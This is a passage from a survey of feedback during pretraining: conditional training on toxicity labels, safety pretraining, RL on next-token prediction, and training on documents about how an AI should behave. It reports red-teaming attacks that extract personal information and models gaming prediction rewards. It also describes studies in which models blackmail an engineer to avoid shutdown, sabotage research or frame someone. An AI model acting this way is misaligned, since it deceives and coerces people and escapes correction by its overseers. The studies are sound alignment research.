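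The label also partly protects the model from hostile prompts. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a standard model infers from the context what kind of text it is continuing, so whoever writes the context controls that inference. If a prompt full of abuse raises the chance of a bad sentence to 80%, the standard model's chance of an insult rises to 48%. With the good label, it would stay at 1%, as long as the prompt does not also change the model's predictions for good sentences.

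In his thesis, Korbak extends the Bayesian view of RLHF to conditional training, which teaches a model the conditional distribution directly instead of updating a finished one.

Labels worked much better on single sentences than on whole documents. Leaving 1% of sentences unlabelled slightly improved the model's general ability. The toxicity threshold was a probability of only 0.00056, so many sentences labelled as bad were probably quite mild.

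### Results of the 2023 experiments

Korbak and colleagues sampled 4,096 texts from each model without a prompt. Average toxicity was 0.0141 after standard pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, and the latter was still falling when training ended. Filtering also worked well and beat conditional training on code style. The two regression methods helped only slightly.

The researchers tested ability partly by fine-tuning each model on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. An untrained network of the same size averaged 53.4.

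| Pretraining objective | GLUE average, toxicity models | GLUE average, personal-information models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted | 58.2 | 70.1 |

Conditional training barely reduced performance on this test. Batch size may partly explain the regression methods' poor results on toxicity. Those two runs used batches of 1,024, while the others used 64, so they made a sixteenth as many updates on the same amount of text. The gap nearly disappeared on personal information, where every method used batches of 64.

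Conditional training did less well on code, where its model solved fewer programming problems than the model with standard pretraining. When each model had 100 attempts, only filtering matched standard pretraining. Conditional training also made the models' output somewhat less varied.

InstructGPT generated prompts for red-teaming, in which an attacker looks for prompts that cause bad output. It generated 20 new prompts in each of ten rounds, using earlier successes as examples. Averaged over all prompts, the conditionally trained models did up to ten times better than the standard ones on toxicity and personal information. The most effective prompt for toxicity produced an average score of 0.96 from the standard model and 0.16 from the conditional one.

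However, the worst cases did not always improve. The most effective prompt for extracting personal information from the conditional model, a list of email addresses, drew 0.058 details per character, compared with 0.036 for the most effective prompt against the standard model. Scores kept rising through all ten rounds, so a more persistent attacker would have done better.

### Feedback from the start or only in fine-tuning

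Korbak and colleagues also took models that had completed 50% or 90% of standard pretraining and trained them with feedback on the remaining tokens. Conditional training from the start gave better scores on all three tasks. For personal information, where lower scores are better, the score was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels for the last half and 0.0023 with labels for the last tenth. In red-teaming on the same task, the model trained with labels throughout took ten rounds to become as leaky as a fine-tuned model was after one.

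The researchers conclude that avoiding bad behaviour from the start works better than learning it and then unlearning it. Other explanations are possible, because the fine-tuned models saw far less labelled text, so the amount of feedback differed as well as its timing. Adding two new tokens to a trained model also made it worse for about 100 million tokens of training, a third of the shorter fine-tuning run.

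The experiment also does not show that conditional pretraining beats RLHF. The team tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because its results were not competitive with supervised fine-tuning. RLHF had worked on much larger models, so the poor results may be due to the small model or the settings.

### Keeping bad text or removing it

Korbak and colleagues argue for labelling bad text and keeping it in the training data. Removing it makes the data smaller and less varied, which can make a model less capable and less robust. Another reason, from later experiments, is that a model that has never seen harmful text may handle it badly.

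Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on web text that classifiers had scored for harm from 0 to 5. After pretraining, every model received the same instruction tuning with safety examples, which brought the share of successful harmful requests close to zero. The differences appeared after a further round of harmless fine-tuning on school mathematics:

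| Pretraining text | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| All text, unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten versions of text scoring 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| With refusals based on text scoring 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| With articles explaining why such behaviour is wrong | 20.0% |

Each of the last three rows adds to the one above it. Filtering alone made the model slightly less safe than doing nothing. The score was still useful for choosing which passages a language model should rewrite and which it should turn into refusals. The later gains come from this synthetic text, so they do not measure the value of keeping the original text.

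In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter OLMo models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, a forum with a lot of abuse. With 10% of the data from 4chan, the base model's toxicity on the ToxiGen test rose from 41.4 to 49.5 out of 100. But after DPO, the model trained with 4chan data scored 27.5 and the clean one 38.9. After SFT the difference was much smaller, 37.6 against 39.3.

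Li and colleagues attribute this to a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which later training can suppress. Their evidence is that simple classifiers detected toxic text more accurately from the activations of the model trained on 4chan data. The benefit shrank when toxic text made up 20% of the data.

The case for removing text from the pretraining data, rather than labelling it, is strongest when the knowledge in it is dangerous, because a model trained on labelled text still learns that knowledge. Anyone who controls the label can use it to request bad text, and anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to ignore it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) therefore filters pretraining data to build tamper-resistant safeguards into models whose weights are public. The arguments for removal and labelling conflict less than they seem to, because a chat model has to recognise abuse to respond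 to it well, but very few users need it to know how to make a weapon.

### When to introduce safety measures

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether labels and rewritten text must be present from the first token to help. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, using the same rewritten text, refusals and harm tags as Maini and colleagues. They introduced these measures at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Until the measures began, they trained the models only on safe text.

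The harm tag, which works differently from the 2023 labels, is a special token scattered through about 5% of the positions in a harmful passage and absent from safe text. A decoding method called SafeBeam keeps ten candidate continuations and repeatedly drops the half most likely to be followed by the tag, using the model's own prediction of the tag as a harm detector.

| Test | Starting point with the safest results |
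|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 20% or 60% |
| After instruction tuning, ordinary sampling | 20% or 60% |
| After mathematics fine-tuning, ordinary sampling | about 20% |
| The same three stages, with SafeBeam | 0% |
| Attack strings optimised against the model, with SafeBeam | 20% or 60% |
| Attack strings optimised against the model, ordinary sampling | no clear difference |

With ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text throughout was the least safe, in line with Maini and colleagues' result. It also answered 6.0% of TriviaQA's factual questions correctly, compared with 12.7% for the model with safety measures from the start. Average scores across seven ability tests varied much less, from 35.6% to 37.2%.

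Sam and colleagues suggest that SafeBeam benefits from an early start because the model has longer to learn what the tag means. For ordinary sampling, they speculate that a model absorbs safety lessons more deeply once it has a basic grasp of language and facts. They acknowledge as a limitation that an earlier start also means more safety text, but point out that more safety text did not consistently make models safer, so quantity cannot explain the whole pattern. The error ranges for ordinary sampling come from repeated sampling of the models and may understate how much results would vary between pretraining runs.

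### Do the findings hold for larger models?

Korbak and colleagues' main claim, that feedback in pretraining is more durable than feedback added later, has some support at 1.7 billion parameters and with about 180 times as much training text as they used. In Maini and colleagues' experiments, about 8% of attacks succeeded after mathematics fine-tuning when pretraining had included harm tags, and about 30% when the tags appeared only in instruction tuning. However, the 8% matches their result for the full recipe, which also included rewritten text, refusals and moral education. With those three methods and no tags, the rate was 20.0%, so the tags seem to account for only part of the difference.

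Results for labels alone are mixed. Li and colleagues tested the two methods from *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* on 1-billion-parameter models. Toxicity on ToxiGen fell from 41.4 to 22.0 with one method and 19.0 with the other. On RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to provoke toxic completions, it fell only from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1, respectively.

Later work found that labels need not reduce ability in much larger models either. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade documents for qualities such as expertise and accuracy, then put a label from low to high before each document. A 7.5-billion-parameter model pretrained from scratch with labels on its mathematics and code averaged 48.7 on eight benchmarks, versus 43.1 without labels. In 12-billion-parameter models that had already seen 12 or 18 trillion tokens,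 further training with labels usually beat the same training without them, although one coding score fell by 4.7 points. The labels describe quality and the tests measure ability, so we can't tell from these results how labels affect toxicity at that scale.

Castillo and colleagues extended the two labels used in 2023 to 844 features of the upcoming text. A separate part of their 3-billion-parameter model takes these features as input. They steered the model towards particular concepts and trained an attacker to write prompts that would undo the steering. The attacker succeeded for 2 of 37 concepts, compared with 21 of 47 against a model of similar size that had learned steering only in fine-tuning. Attacks that directly altered the internal activations of Castillo and colleagues' model still weakened the steering considerably.

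Korbak and colleagues expected scoring to take little compute compared with pretraining, since a scorer can be much smaller than the model. Whether it does depends on how detailed the labels are. Castillo and colleagues used 5–10% of their compute for labelling, but only because they reused the same text for nearly ten passes. They estimate that labelling enough text for a single pass would take about half as much compute as pretraining. Cui and colleagues reduced the compute needed by labelling selectively. In one of their experiments, labelling 15% of the data gave almost the same average score as labelling all of it.

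## Next-token prediction turned into a reinforcement learning task

Korbak and colleagues scored the text used to train a model, but several teams have since used such text to score the model's own output. The model is given part of a document, generates some reasoning, called a thought, and predicts what comes next. The document's actual continuation determines the reward. Any document can therefore supply problems for RL, without labellers or questions with known answers.

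### Rewarding a correct prediction

In June 2025, Dong, Dong and colleagues introduced Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT). The model gets the beginning of a text, reasons at length and then predicts what comes next. It receives a reward of 1 if the prediction matches the text exactly and 0 otherwise. A prediction may cover several tokens as long as it ends at a token boundary. The model makes eight attempts at each position, and GRPO compares them, as it did for R1-Zero.

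The text came from OmniMATH, a set of 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions. Most tokens are easy to predict without reasoning, so the researchers used a small model to find the positions where its predictions were uncertain and trained only on those. They started from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers. The table gives the share of tokens predicted correctly on 200 held-out samples, with positions grouped by how uncertain the starting model's predictions were.

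| Model and method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, immediate prediction | 41.6% | 29.5% | 20.4% |
| Starting model, reasoning first | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| After RPT, reasoning first | 45.1% | 33.6% | 23.8% |

The starting model predicted far worse when it reasoned before answering, partly because the task was unfamiliar. In a separate test, rewording the prompt raised its accuracy from 3% to 6%. Much of the training therefore went into learning what the task was. The trained model improves on immediate prediction by 3 to 4 points, and each prediction now requires a long stretch of reasoning.

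The trained model also did somewhat better on ordinary tests. With reasoning allowed both before and after training, its score rose from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge and reasoning test, and from 36.1% to 39.0% on SuperGPQA, which has graduate-level questions. The paper also claims a lead of about 22 points on MMLU-Pro over a 32-billion-parameter model, but its table shows a lead of 14.6 points. The larger model also had to answer without reasoning.

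### Rewarding a useful thought

RPT gives no credit for a near miss. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, published in October 2025, instead reward a thought for making the true next token more probable. For a thought c before token x_t, the reward is

$$r(c)=\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t},c)-\log \bar p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

The first term is the log-probability of the true token after the thought. The second is its log-probability without a thought, computed with a slowly updated average of the model's recent weights.

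Suppose the true token has a probability of 0.10 without a thought. A useful thought that raises this to 0.25 receives a reward of ln(0.25/0.10), or about 0.92. A harmful thought that lowers it to 0.05 receives ln(0.05/0.10), or about −0.69. Under RPT, a prediction made after the useful thought would receive a reward of 1 in a quarter of attempts and 0 in the rest, so training would need many attempts to distinguish the two thoughts. RLP calculates the difference directly from the probabilities.

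As in GRPO, the update compares each reward with the average for its group. If the group contains only these two thoughts, the average is 0.11, so the useful thought is 0.80 above it and the harmful one 0.80 below. The update then makes the tokens of the useful thought more likely and those of the harmful thought less likely. It does not train directly on the true token, although the same network writes the thoughts and makes the predictions.

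On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, RLP raised the average score on a set of mathematics and science tests from 30.3 to 36.0. That is a gain of 5.7 points, or 19% in relative terms, which is the figure the paper reports. Further next-token training on the same text raised the average only to 30.9.

RLP also generates a lot of text, which takes compute, so a fair comparison has to give next-token training more data. Hatamizadeh and colleagues estimated that RLP on 170 million tokens used about as much compute as next-token training on 6 billion. They ran both on Nemotron-CrossThink, a collection of reasoning data, and averaged the scores from a slightly different set of tests.

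| Further training of Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Tokens of text | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 34.2 |
| Next-token prediction | 170 million | 35.0 |
| Next-token prediction | 6 billion | 38.0 |
| RLP | 170 million | 43.4 |

The estimate assumes that generating a token takes as much computation as training on one, although generating takes about a third as many operations. In that respect the comparison favours next-token prediction.

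Hatamizadeh and colleagues also compared RLP with their own runs of RPT. When both methods used the same OmniMATH text, RLP averaged 43.4 and RPT 41.7, even though RPT received rewards at more positions. With equal numbers of rewarded tokens on Nemotron-CrossThink, RLP averaged 42.9 and RPT 35.7, a relative advantage of 20% for RLP.

The benefit of RLP shrinks once the models go through SFT and RL with verifiable rewards. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the lead over the base model without RLP fell from 5.7 points to 3.2. The drop was much larger for Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2. RLP raised its average by 18.5 points, from 42.8 to 61.3, but after identical post-training the lead was only 2.8 points, 68.1 to 65.3. Ordinary post-training would therefore have produced most of the 18.5-point gain anyway.

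### Scoring whole sentences

A single token often carries little meaning, so *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2025) has the model predict a whole sentence. In one version of the task the model gets only the preceding text, and in the other it also gets the sentence after the missing one.

A second language model acts as judge and gives 1 if the prediction has the same meaning as the beginning of the real continuation, and 0 otherwise. An exact check would be useless here because a correct sentence can be worded in many ways. For example, if the text continues "The sine term is zero, so only the cosine remains", the prediction "Only the cosine part is left, since the sine vanishes" should score 1. The judge can recognise such paraphrases, but unlike a program that compares characters, it can make mistakes.

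The first version of the judge required the prediction to match exactly one sentence. This worked poorly because sentences ranged from a single formula to a complete solution step, so the model often predicted more than one sentence. Training became more stable and results improved when the judge received several of the following sentences and accepted any prediction that matched their beginning.

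The researchers first fine-tuned each base model on instruction data so that it could follow the task. RL on sentence prediction then raised Qwen3-4B's score from 59.7% to 64.8% on MMLU-Pro and from 20.6% to 27.2% on AIME 2024. From the same starting point, ordinary RL on mathematics problems with checked answers reached 27.6% on AIME, and using both methods in sequence reached 29.9%. Predicting sentences was about as useful for competition mathematics as ordinary RL, and the two were partly complementary. However, the training text included selected mathematics questions with answers as well as web text.

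### A lower bound on the log-probability of the text

RLP's reward looks new, but it serves the same objective as ordinary pretraining. Let π(c) be the probability that the model writes thought c after some text, and p(x | c) the probability it then gives to the true next token x. A model that always thinks before it predicts gives x an overall probability of

$$\tilde p(x)=\sum_c \pi(c)\,p(x\mid c)$$

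Jensen's inequality says that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. Applied to this sum, it gives

$$\log \tilde p(x)\;\ge\;\sum_c \pi(c)\log p(x\mid c)$$

The right-hand side is the average log-probability of the token given sampled thoughts. It equals RLP's average reward plus the token's log-probability without a thought, which doesn't depend on the thought sampled. Summing the inequality over a document's tokens gives a lower bound on the document's log-probability. Raising RLP's reward therefore raises a lower bound on the quantity that next-token prediction maximises.

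Suppose the model in the earlier example writes the useful and the harmful thought equally often. The overall probability of the true token is then 0.15, and ln 0.15 is −1.90. The average of ln 0.25 and ln 0.05 is −2.19, so the bound is 0.29 too low.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* that this gap is the KL divergence between the model's distribution over thoughts and the distribution given the true token. Here the model writes each thought half the time, but knowing the token would change the odds to five to one in favour of the useful thought. The gap closes if every thought leads to the same prediction. Averaging the probabilities from several thoughts before taking the logarithm also narrows it, and with two thoughts at a time the bound in the example rises to −2.04. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) had already treated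 reasoning as a hidden variable behind the text, using the idea to train models to sample useful chains of reasoning.

The bound applies to a model that thinks before it predicts. It does not guarantee that the same model will predict better without thinking first.

RPT's average reward is the probability of predicting the true token, without a logarithm, which pushes the model towards the most common continuation. Suppose that in the boiling-water example, seven in ten documents continue with "degrees" and the rest with "Celsius". A model that predicts "degrees" 70% of the time and "Celsius" otherwise will match the text in 58% of cases, but one that always predicts "degrees" will match it in 70%. RLP's average reward, by contrast, is highest when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the data, as in pretraining.

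### What is still reinforcement learning

The text supplies the correct next token, but it does not contain a correct thought. The model has to sample its own thoughts and learn from scores which ones helped. In the method of Tang and colleagues, the gradient of the lower bound splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\underbrace{\log p_\theta(x\mid c)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(c)}_{\text{reinforcement learning}}+\underbrace{\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x\mid c)}_{\text{supervised learning}}\big]$$

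The first part makes a thought more or less likely according to how well the model predicted the token after it. The second is the ordinary next-token gradient, computed with the thought in the context. Without thoughts, only the second part remains, which is ordinary next-token training. RLP uses only the first part, so it learns by reinforcement learning, though its objective comes from pretraining.

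### A reward without human judgment of behaviour

The reward measures how well the model predicts the text, so it does not reflect human judgment of good behaviour. If the next word in a blog post is an insult, a thought that raises its probability from 0.10 to 0.25 receives a reward of 0.92. A thought that raises the probability of the next step of a proof by the same factor receives the same reward, and so does one that helps equally in predicting a statement, whether the statement is true or false. Korbak and colleagues' scorers would have marked the insult as bad, and an RLHF reward model might penalise an answer that contained it.

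The judge in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* does not change this, since it is instructed only to decide whether two passages mean the same thing. People still influence the result when they choose and filter the text, as they do in ordinary pretraining. But these methods are meant to improve a model's reasoning, so a developer who wants it to be honest or polite still needs another source of feedback.

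### Can a model game these rewards?

An earlier method, Quiet-STaR (2024), also rewarded thoughts that helped prediction. Dong and colleagues say that models tended to exploit this reward by repeating the target token in the thought, and they chose an exact-match reward for RPT to reduce this risk. A model can't earn RPT's reward by exploiting a faulty grader, but it can earn it by guessing a common word without real reasoning.

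RLP's reward is also hard to game in the usual ways, because the model writes its thought before it sees the next token, and greater confidence in a wrong token lowers the reward. But a thought can be useful for prediction without containing much reasoning. In one example from the paper, a news story about a school ornament competition, the model writes that the next sentence will probably add a detail about the contest and should keep a neutral tone. This is sensible advice for continuing a news story, but it is very different from solving a problem.

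The true token in the text prevents some kinds of gaming. The paper credits this protection to the slowly updated no-thought prediction, but that prediction has no effect on the update in the published formulas. All the thoughts in a group share the same no-thought probability, so it cancels when the program subtracts the group's average reward. If that probability were 0.01 instead of 0.10 in the example, both rewards would rise by 2.3, and the two thoughts would still be 0.80 above and below the average.

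The sentence judge is the most exposed to gaming because it is a learned model. It might accept a vague sentence that fits many continuations. The rule that a prediction need only match the beginning of the real text could also favour short, safe predictions. DeepSeek tried to avoid this kind of risk by using fixed checks for reasoning.

### A test on ordinary text

RPT's first experiment used mathematics solutions and a model that could already reason. Xing, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *PretrainZero*, tried a similar method on Wikipedia, starting from base models. When they chose uncertain tokens, as RPT does, training collapsed. They explain that uncertain tokens in a mathematics solution are usually hard but learnable, while many in raw text are unpredictable. Soon the attempts in a group were either all right or all wrong, which left no differences in reward for GRPO to use. Choosing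 tokens at random worked better. This suggests that RPT's way of choosing tokens depends on clean data, although the experiment was not an exact replication because both the text and the starting model differed.

Their own method trains the model to choose its problems, favouring ones that are difficult but possible. The model first picks a few words to hide in a passage, then tries eight times to recover them from the surrounding text. Each correct recovery earns a reward of 1. The choice of words earns a reward equal to the share of attempts that failed, or zero if all eight failed. For example, words recovered in two of eight attempts earn 0.75, and words recovered every time earn zero.

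After 2,000 steps, Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 51.9% to 60.4% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 55.2% when the hidden words were random. As with RLP, later training reduced the advantage. After the same RL on questions with answers, the model scored 61.2%, compared with 58.8% for a model that skipped the Wikipedia stage.

These studies often compare their method with further next-token training on the same text, which can be a poor baseline. In Xing and colleagues' experiment, such training cut the 4-billion-parameter model's overall average from 32.4 to 15.9. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, it cut accuracy on a set of reasoning problems from 51.2% to 10.7%. The starting model is a better baseline, because a method can beat the weakened model without improving on the original. On the same reasoning problems, RPT scored 56.3%, compared with 51.2% for the starting model. After further RL on both,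 the scores were 58.3% and 52.7%. But the test had only 200 questions, so the final lead amounts to about 11 of them.

### Starting models, cost and scale

Despite the word "pretraining" in their names, all four methods start from models that have already had a great deal of it.

| Method | Starting models | Text | What earns a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPT | a 14B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | mathematics problems and solutions | an exact prediction |
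| Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data | Qwen3 and Llama base models after SFT | filtered web text and mathematics questions | a sentence the judge accepts |
| RLP | Qwen3 base models and Nemotron checkpoints | web text, papers, textbooks and reasoning data | a higher probability for the true token |
| PretrainZero | Qwen3 and SmolLM3 base models | Wikipedia | exact recovery of hidden words |

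An untrained network could not start this way because its thoughts would be random tokens, which would not help it predict anything. The earliest checkpoint in the RLP experiments had already seen 4 trillion tokens, about a fifth of its planned pretraining. RLP on another billion tokens raised its average score from 12.1 to 24.1. Even this checkpoint was far later than those on which Bansal and colleagues ran standard RL. In practice, these methods are closer to midtraining or an early RL stage than to a replacement for pretraining.

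The main obstacle to using these methods earlier and more widely is the amount of computation they require. RPT can generate eight responses of up to 8,192 tokens each, or about 65,000 tokens in total, to learn from one position. RLP generates up to 16 thoughts of 2,048 tokens, or about 33,000 tokens. Its developers therefore applied it to one random token per document. In 200 steps with 512 documents each, only about 102,000 of the 170 million tokens in the text produced a reward. Covering every position in a corpus of 1 billion tokens with RLP could require generating 33 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as K2-Horizon's entire pretraining used.

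Shortening the thoughts to save compute can hurt performance. With a limit of 64 tokens, RLP reduced the 1.7-billion-parameter model's average from 34.0 to 11.5, and even with 512 tokens it reached only 24.7. The average rose to 42.2 with 2,048 tokens and barely changed with 4,096. At one token per document, an RLP step took about 2.25 times as long as an SFT step with the same number of examples.

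The largest model in these four studies is a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active for each token. PretrainZero raised that model's overall average from 38.9 to 43.6. *LoopRPT* (2026) adapts reinforcement learning on next-token prediction to looped language models, which refine an internal state several times before each prediction instead of writing out a thought.

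Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From P(y|x) to P(y)*, keep the usual reward for correct answers to mathematics problems but update the probability of the model's reasoning without the question. The model is given the question when it answers, and the program removes it before the update. Reinforcing correct answers in this way eventually made the model worse, while penalising wrong ones quickly improved it. A short phase of such penalties followed by ordinary GRPO gave Qwen3-4B an average of 57.5% on six mathematics tests, compared with 55.8% for GRPO alone.

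## Claude: training on documents about how an AI should behave

The rewards in the previous section measured how well a model predicts text, whatever the text is about. If the text describes how an AI should behave, learning to predict it may also affect the model's behaviour. Anthropic now trains its Claude models partly on such documents, using the ordinary next-token loss and no reward. Its earlier method also began with written principles, but used them to produce training answers and a reward.

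### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic described the earlier method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wrote a short list of principles, called the constitution, and trained a model in two stages. In the supervised stage, a model answered harmful requests, criticised each answer against one of the principles, and rewrote it. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

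In the reinforcement learning stage, the fine-tuned model wrote pairs of answers, and a language model chose the answer in each pair that better fitted a principle. These choices replaced human comparisons for harmlessness, but people still compared answers for helpfulness. The rest of the process resembled InstructGPT's.

The final model was therefore trained on the principles only indirectly, through rewritten answers and scores. The 2026 work also trains the model on text that explains the principles.

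### Advice about ethical dilemmas

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates why Claude 4 behaved this way and what training would stop it. The paper concludes that earlier training had mostly not encouraged the behaviour but had left a gap, since nearly all of Claude 4's alignment training consisted of chats without tools. When a test put the model in charge of a company's email, it seems to have fallen back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

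To fix this, the researchers used Claude to generate tens of thousands of similar dilemmas. They first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 responses in which the AI did not take the harmful option, but this helped surprisingly little. It worked much better to generate the responses with added instructions to think about honesty, rules and human authority, then delete those instructions before training. These responses explained why the harmful option was wrong instead of just ignoring it.

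In the best data, the user faces a dilemma in which breaking a norm or evading oversight would achieve a reasonable goal. The user asks the AI for advice, and the AI gives a careful answer. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
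| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same kind, with more data | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | 1% or less |

The quality of the answers mattered a lot. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, much as in the first stage of Constitutional AI. Without this step, the rate of harmful actions was 19%. The advice data's advantage may therefore come as much from better answers as from putting the user in the dilemma.

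Training on scenarios close to the test also makes the test less informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such dilemmas and almost never used blackmail, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. In the experiments, the model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour.

### Documents and stories about Claude

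Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, followed by a small amount of general chat training. Training on a large, carefully built set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The stories gave the characters' reasons as well as their actions. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test.

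Models learned the constitution's content better from documents than from question-and-answer chats with the same information. Kutasov and colleagues suggest this is because models learn most of their facts from documents in pretraining, so they readily absorb new facts in that form. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to resort to blackmail less, so they had done more than memorise the text. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, so they had not fully adopted the character the documents described.

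### Identical fine-tuning, different values

Documents can also influence what a model learns from later examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, showed this with preferences about cheese. They wrote two specifications, documents that describe a model's intended behaviour. One explained the preferences as a liking for affordable things, and the other as a liking for American things. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on documents about one of the specifications, and then fine-tuned both on the same chats, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

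Bayes' rule gives a simple picture of why this happens. Let A be the hypothesis that the assistant values affordability, B the hypothesis that it values American things, and D the cheese chats. Then

$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid B)}$$

Both hypotheses predict the chats equally well, so the last ratio is 1 and the chats leave the odds unchanged. If the documents have already made A nine times as likely as B, A stays nine times as likely. But the chats do make both hypotheses more likely than the alternative that the assistant has no such values. In the experiment, documents and chats together worked better than documents with general instruction training.

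Li and colleagues then tested whether training on documents could reduce harmful actions by AI agents facing replacement. Their specification explained why fear of termination can distort judgment. The fine-tuning examples were single-turn conversations, very different from the tests, in which the model worked as a company's email agent.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, harmful actions | Qwen3-32B, harmful actions |
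|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on answers with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Li and colleagues say the advantage might not hold up under heavy reasoning training. With up to 80,000 fine-tuning examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B came close to zero harmful actions with or without the documents, so the test couldn't separate the two methods.

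They also compared ways of writing a specification. After training on bare rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases. Adding explanations of the values behind the rules reduced this to 2%, while adding more detailed rules instead reduced it to 12%. Both additions lowered the overall rate of harmful actions.

### Documents throughout pretraining

The Anthropic experiments added documents to models that had finished pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. They wanted to know whether descriptions of misbehaving AIs make a model misbehave, an effect they call self-fulfilling misalignment. Some earlier studies had scored, labelled or filtered harmful text in general, rather than text about AI.

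In their test, the model chooses between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios. The synthetic documents, about 1% of the training text, describe AIs that face similar choices. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last column gives results after SFT and DPO, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI | Base model | After SFT and DPO |
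|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34% |
| Most AI-related text removed | 31% | 28% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 21% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 9% |

The gap between the model trained on ordinary text and the one trained on text with aligned documents narrowed from 36 points to 25, so most of it remained. Without the instruction, the model trained with aligned documents got slightly worse in post-training, from 9% to 13%. The researchers think this is because the safety examples in post-training dealt with misuse by people rather than deception or power-seeking by AIs.

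The model trained on documents about misaligned AIs did better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour made that behaviour easier for later training to target, as in the 4chan experiments. But when they added the same kind of documents only near the end of base-model training, the model was still worse than the baseline after post-training.

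The drop from 45% to 9% is less impressive than it looks. Random guessing would score 50%, so the baseline may partly reflect a small model's poor grasp of the questions. The researchers also generated thousands of documents for each of these scenarios. But the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on questions from textbooks, for which they generated no documents. The training lowered the average score across seven benchmarks by 2 to 4 points.

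Adding only 500 million tokens of the documents at the end of base-model training worked almost as well as including them throughout. The rate after post-training was 15%, compared with 13%. Stories worked much less well than these targeted documents, unlike in Anthropic's experiments. Many of a story's tokens go to plot and setting, and a small model may not be able to apply a lesson from a peaceful story to a high-stakes choice.

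### What later reward-based training does to the effect

Tice and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning (RL), which now makes up much more of post-training, but Kutasov and colleagues did, using a small Claude model. Models trained on constitution documents began RL with better scores and kept their advantage. But the researchers chose RL tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. The result therefore does not show what happens when the reward is unrelated to what the documents teach or conflicts with it.

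OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) covers the indifferent case. The company trained a model similar to its o4-mini on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents, then applied SFT and RL on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, without safety training. It compared models trained on aligned documents, misaligned documents and no documents. On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the three models still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. On tests in which the model acted as an agent, their average scores did not differ significantly.

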